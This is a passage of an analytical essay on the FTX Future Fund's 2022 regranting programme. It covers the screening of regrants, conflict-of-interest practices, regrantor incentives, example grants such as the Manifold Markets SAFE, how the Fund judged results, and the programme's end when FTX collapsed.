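Beckstead wrote the May post partly to rebut the impression that the Fund approved grants with hardly any thought. But the post does not make clear whether the lighter review for regrants included a second endorsement and a final sign-off, so only one staff member may have looked at a small regrant before the Fund paid it.

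When screening a grant for risk, a staff member can often see within an hour that the project might break the law or embarrass its funder. Predicting that a promising student will get little out of a summer of research is much harder, and the Fund mostly left that kind of judgement to regrantors. It also acknowledged that staff may have turned down worthwhile grants out of caution because they were unsure about the downsides.

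### Conflicts of interest

A_donor asked whether regrantors could fund people they knew, and pointed out that a strict ban would have blocked several of A_donor's own most promising grants, which had come through personal contacts. Aschenbrenner replied that regrantors could fund people they knew if they disclosed any conflict of interest. The Fund might then reject the grant if it was uncomfortable with the connection.

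Aschenbrenner's reply did not define a conflict of interest, and the rule depended on regrantors to recognise and report one. Staff might have known about a friendship within their own circles, but they were much less likely to know about one outside them, where the Fund most wanted regrantors to look.

Linch (2022), in *Some unfun lessons I learned as a junior grantmaker*, described one person's way of handling the problem. Linchuan Zhang, who wrote the post under that name, had at first stepped aside from decisions involving even small conflicts. By May 2022 Zhang had settled on a sliding scale:

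| Relationship with the applicant | Zhang's usual response |
|---|---|
| Romantic | Definitely step aside |
| Employment or shared housing | Very likely step aside |
| Close friendship | Probably step aside |
| Other | Disclose it, but normally still take part |

Zhang also tried to avoid becoming too friendly with grantees. The argument for tolerating weaker conflicts was that the effective altruism community is small, and the person with the most connections to an applicant often knows the most about them. If that person always steps aside, the decision gets worse and their colleagues have to spend time catching up.

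This was a personal policy, not a Future Fund rule. Zhang was writing about grantmaking in general, mostly from experience on a committee at the Long-Term Future Fund. The policy also fits a committee better than regranting, because colleagues can still make the decision when a committee member steps aside, whereas a project may have nobody to propose it if a regrantor does. Disclosure was probably the more practical rule for regrantors, though it relied more on the staff's check.

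After FTX collapsed, Aaron Chang complained on the EA Forum that individual regrantors had needed to "reinvent the wheel" on conflicts of interest. Chang thought Zhang's scale was good for Zhang's situation but wanted funders to have proper policies, and quoted the MacArthur Foundation's as an example. MacArthur tells people with a conflict not to vote on or approve the grant, and leaves the decision to someone without one. It also keeps a record, which its general counsel reports to an audit committee each year.

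The complaint seems partly fair. The Fund had a disclosure rule, and its detailed guidance to regrantors may have covered conflicts more fully. Its staff also made the final decision, much as MacArthur requires. But a regrantor with a conflict could still argue for the grant to reviewers who had agreed to defer to the regrantor on its merits. If the Fund kept a register of disclosed conflicts, it did not publish it.

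Two of the Fund's staff, Beckstead and MacAskill, were also trustees of the Centre for Effective Altruism, which received about $14 million in a staff-led grant. The June update does not mention whether they stood aside from that decision.

### What the Fund paid regrantors to do

The Fund did not publish how much it paid regrantors or explain how it measured the volume and quality it rewarded. Paying for volume makes sense when the work is part-time and finding projects takes effort, but it also gives regrantors a reason to favour proposals that staff will approve easily. If volume meant dollars, a regrantor would have earned more from one large grant to an established group than from twenty student stipends that took far longer to arrange.

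The part of regrantors' pay tied to later funding from the Fund rewarded them for finding small projects that could grow, which the Fund particularly wanted. It did less to reward finding projects that needed money only once. Moncef Slaoui's memoir, for example, would not need a second grant once written, however good it was. This part of the pay also gave regrantors a reason to learn the staff's tastes, although the Fund had recruited them partly to make up for its own blind spots.

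Top-ups for active regrantors were an incentive too. They moved money to people who were using it, but the staff awarded the first ones by mid-June, when hardly any of the projects could have produced results, so they could judge only how sensible the grants looked. Budgets also expired at the end of the trial, so a regrantor who waited for a better opportunity risked losing the money.

It is hard to tell how much any of this affected regrantors' choices. Most regrantors were still inactive in June, so the pay did not push everyone into spending. One regrantor told the Fund that most of the value of the role came from encouraging people to start projects, even if another funder suited them better. Pay based on the volume of regrants would not have rewarded that.

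### Two regrants

The 24-hour approval of Braden Leach's $175,000 grant shows the advantage of speed. A careful funder that took a month would probably have lost him to the law firm.

The Fund had made more than 30 grants for training and career changes, starting at $1,450. Leach's was at the very top of the range, yet the Fund approved it in a day. In that time staff could look for legal problems or an obvious conflict of interest, but they could not have done much independent research on Leach, so they were relying on the regrantor's judgement. The grant was fairly easy to screen, though, because it paid one person to do policy research at an established university centre.

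For the $1 million investment in Manifold Markets, Zhang offered to lead the company's first investment round with $250,000 at a $10 million valuation cap, and to add $750,000 if Manifold raised the same amount from other investors. The contract was a SAFE (simple agreement for future equity), in which an investor pays now and receives shares later. The cap sets the highest company valuation at which the money converts into shares, so $250,000 would buy roughly 2.5% of Manifold, or more if the valuation turned out lower.

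Manifold would receive the larger payment, three quarters of the money, only if other investors also risked their own funds on the company. This condition added a check that the Fund's screening did not provide. Austin Chen later wrote that Manifold's founders had not appreciated the wisdom of the condition at the time, but that it forced them to learn how to pitch to investors.

Bankman-Fried signed the agreement himself and emailed the company "done!" The equity went to his trading firm, Alameda Research, so any profit would have gone there first, although the investment had come through a philanthropic programme. The Fund had said it would check recommendations against its charitable mission and tax status, but did not explain how this worked when a company held the resulting shares.

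Manifold also applied to the Fund for $500,000 to start prediction markets for charity. The Fund took eight weeks to decide instead of the usual two, and Chen recalled that it seemed embarrassed by the delay. Chen has since worked on the funder's side and now thinks eight weeks was reasonable.

### How the Fund judged the results

In June the staff were pleased with the regrants. They thought the regrants were about as good as the projects they funded in other ways, and few proposals had looked harmful or otherwise inappropriate.

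Their estimate that they would probably have been happy with about 80% of the regrants, by value, without special deference depends heavily on a few large grants:

| Size of regrant | Number | Share of all regrants | Value | Share of value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under $50,000 | 110 | 65% | $2M | 6% |
| $50,000 to $500,000 | 47 | 28% | $7M | 22% |
| $500,000 or more | 11 | 7% | $23M | 72% |

(The rounded values add up to $32 million, slightly more than the Fund's total of about $31 million.)

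The remaining 20% comes to about $6 million. The staff could have had doubts about all 110 small grants and more than half of the medium-sized ones and still have reported the same figure. They would then have been happy with only about a fifth of the regrants by number. Nothing suggests they were that sceptical, but the 80% figure is compatible with almost any opinion of the small grants. Those grants matter for judging the programme because many went to the newcomers the Fund hoped regrantors would find.

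The staff were also assessing grants they had already approved, and a percentage of approved grants leaves out the proposals they rejected. The Fund did not publish how many it rejected. It approved 11 of Greg Colbourn's 21 proposals, but those 11 made up only 32% of the money Colbourn had asked for. If the Fund paid the approved grants in full, the average rejected proposal was more than twice as large as the average approved one. Colbourn thought, however, that the Fund held regrantors with budgets of their own to a lower standard.

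If the screening was reliable, the low number of harmful proposals may mean that regrantors were careful or that the guidance had put them off risky ideas. But reviewers could also have reported few because they were hurried and missed problems. In June, the staff knew that some grants might look clearly poor in retrospect, and said it was too early to judge whether regrantors had wasted much money.

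Regranting seems to have saved staff time. It took less than half as much staff time per dollar as the open call, and the average regrant was about half the size of the average open-call grant, so staff spent less than a quarter as much time on each regrant as on each open-call grant. The open-call figure includes time spent on more than 1,600 unsuccessful applications, so staff did not necessarily examine each successful applicant four times as closely.

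### After the money went out

The Fund explained much more about how it approved grants than about what it did afterwards. Its announcement and June update do not mention progress reports, milestones or visits to grantees. Staff may still have followed the larger projects, and they would have had to look again at any project they considered funding a second time.

Elizabeth Van Nostrand, a freelance researcher, has described her experience as a small grantee. In the summer of 2022 she received two grants totalling $33,000 to find or train research analysts and assistants. The project finished with about 20% of the money unspent. Before FTX went bankrupt, her regrantor had given her permission to use the remainder for anything reasonable.

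This was convenient for a grantee with a long list of other ideas, and the sum was only about $6,000. But the staff had screened only the original project. Van Nostrand did not say whether the regrantor had asked the Fund first. If regrantors could generally approve such changes on their own, they had more freedom over a grant after it was made than before.

Van Nostrand also recalled that FTX told her she did not need to pay tax on the grants. She considered this the clearest sign she received that something was wrong at the foundation, though at the time she attributed it to the usual messiness of effective altruism. One grantee's experience cannot show how well the Fund handled tax in general, but hers suggests that the Fund could check a grant against its own tax status and still give the grantee bad advice.

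In May, the Fund invited the public to report, anonymously if they wished, grants they considered significant mistakes. Peter Wildeford commented on Beckstead's post that this was difficult while many grants remained undisclosed, and Bankman-Fried agreed. The lists of grants published at the end of June helped but were incomplete. Another commenter, Tee, wanted the Fund to invest in monitoring and evaluation that outsiders could understand.

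The Fund was developing a standard way to estimate the cost-effectiveness of its grants and investments, hoping to evaluate its programmes more reliably. Zhang argued in the same period that grantmakers learn little about their own ability by spending longer on each decision, and that they need feedback from others and careful studies of what past grants achieved. If that is right, a fast approval process is defensible, but only if somebody does those studies later.

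### Control or influence

In November 2022, commenters on Deogin's post argued about whether regrantors had really controlled the Fund's money. Colbourn had written that very few people controlled most of the funding in effective altruism. Neel Nanda replied that this was not true of the Future Fund because it had a large regranting programme, even though regrantors could not do whatever they wanted.

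Colbourn replied that the Fund's veto left regrantors with influence but not control, because control lay with whoever could legally authorise a payment. Colbourn counted five such people at the Fund, whom the foundation's four board members could presumably overrule. To distribute control, a funder would have to give regrantors the money outright. Colbourn was torn about doing so because of the unilateralist's curse.

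Charlie Guthmann went further and suggested that if regrantors were just passing ideas to the staff, the programme was mainly a way to attract more applicants and filter out the worst. Guthmann wanted to compare the number of regrants proposed with the number approved, which would help settle the question.

Colbourn was right about formal authority, as Bankman-Fried's signature on the Manifold agreement illustrates. But Guthmann's description seems too dismissive. The staff would not have known about most of the projects without regrantors, and by their own account they did not reassess each one from scratch. A regrantor with a budget could usually decide whether a small project got money, unless someone at the Fund saw a reason to stop it. For large investments, the regrantor was probably closer to an influential adviser.

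### The review due in October

The Fund planned to review both its process and the quality of the grants after the trial, when it expected to know more about how some of the new projects were doing. On 18 October Carson Jones asked below the February announcement whether the programme had finished and whether regrantors could still make grants, but nobody answered.

FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November. The Fund's team announced their resignations the same day, according to the American Bankruptcy Institute's summary of a Reuters report (ABI 2023). Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues wrote in their resignation letter that they could no longer process grants and had "fundamental questions about the legitimacy and integrity" of the businesses behind the money. They expected the Fund to be unable to honour many grants it had committed to. The staff may have begun the review in the weeks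 before this, but the Fund does not appear to have published one.

The screening covered risks from grantees and regrantors, but the largest risk turned out to be the donor. In May, Wildeford had asked Beckstead, also without getting an answer, whether it was a mistake to put "FTX" so prominently in the Fund's name, since a scandal at the company could harm effective altruism.

Some university researchers never received the money the Fund had promised them, and other grantees tried to pay theirs back. Van Nostrand stopped her project when she heard that FTX was in trouble. She later spent months emailing the FTX estate, which manages what remains of the company for its creditors, to return her unspent grant money. The estate did not reply, and she decided to give the money to Feeding America, a hunger charity, if she did not hear back soon.
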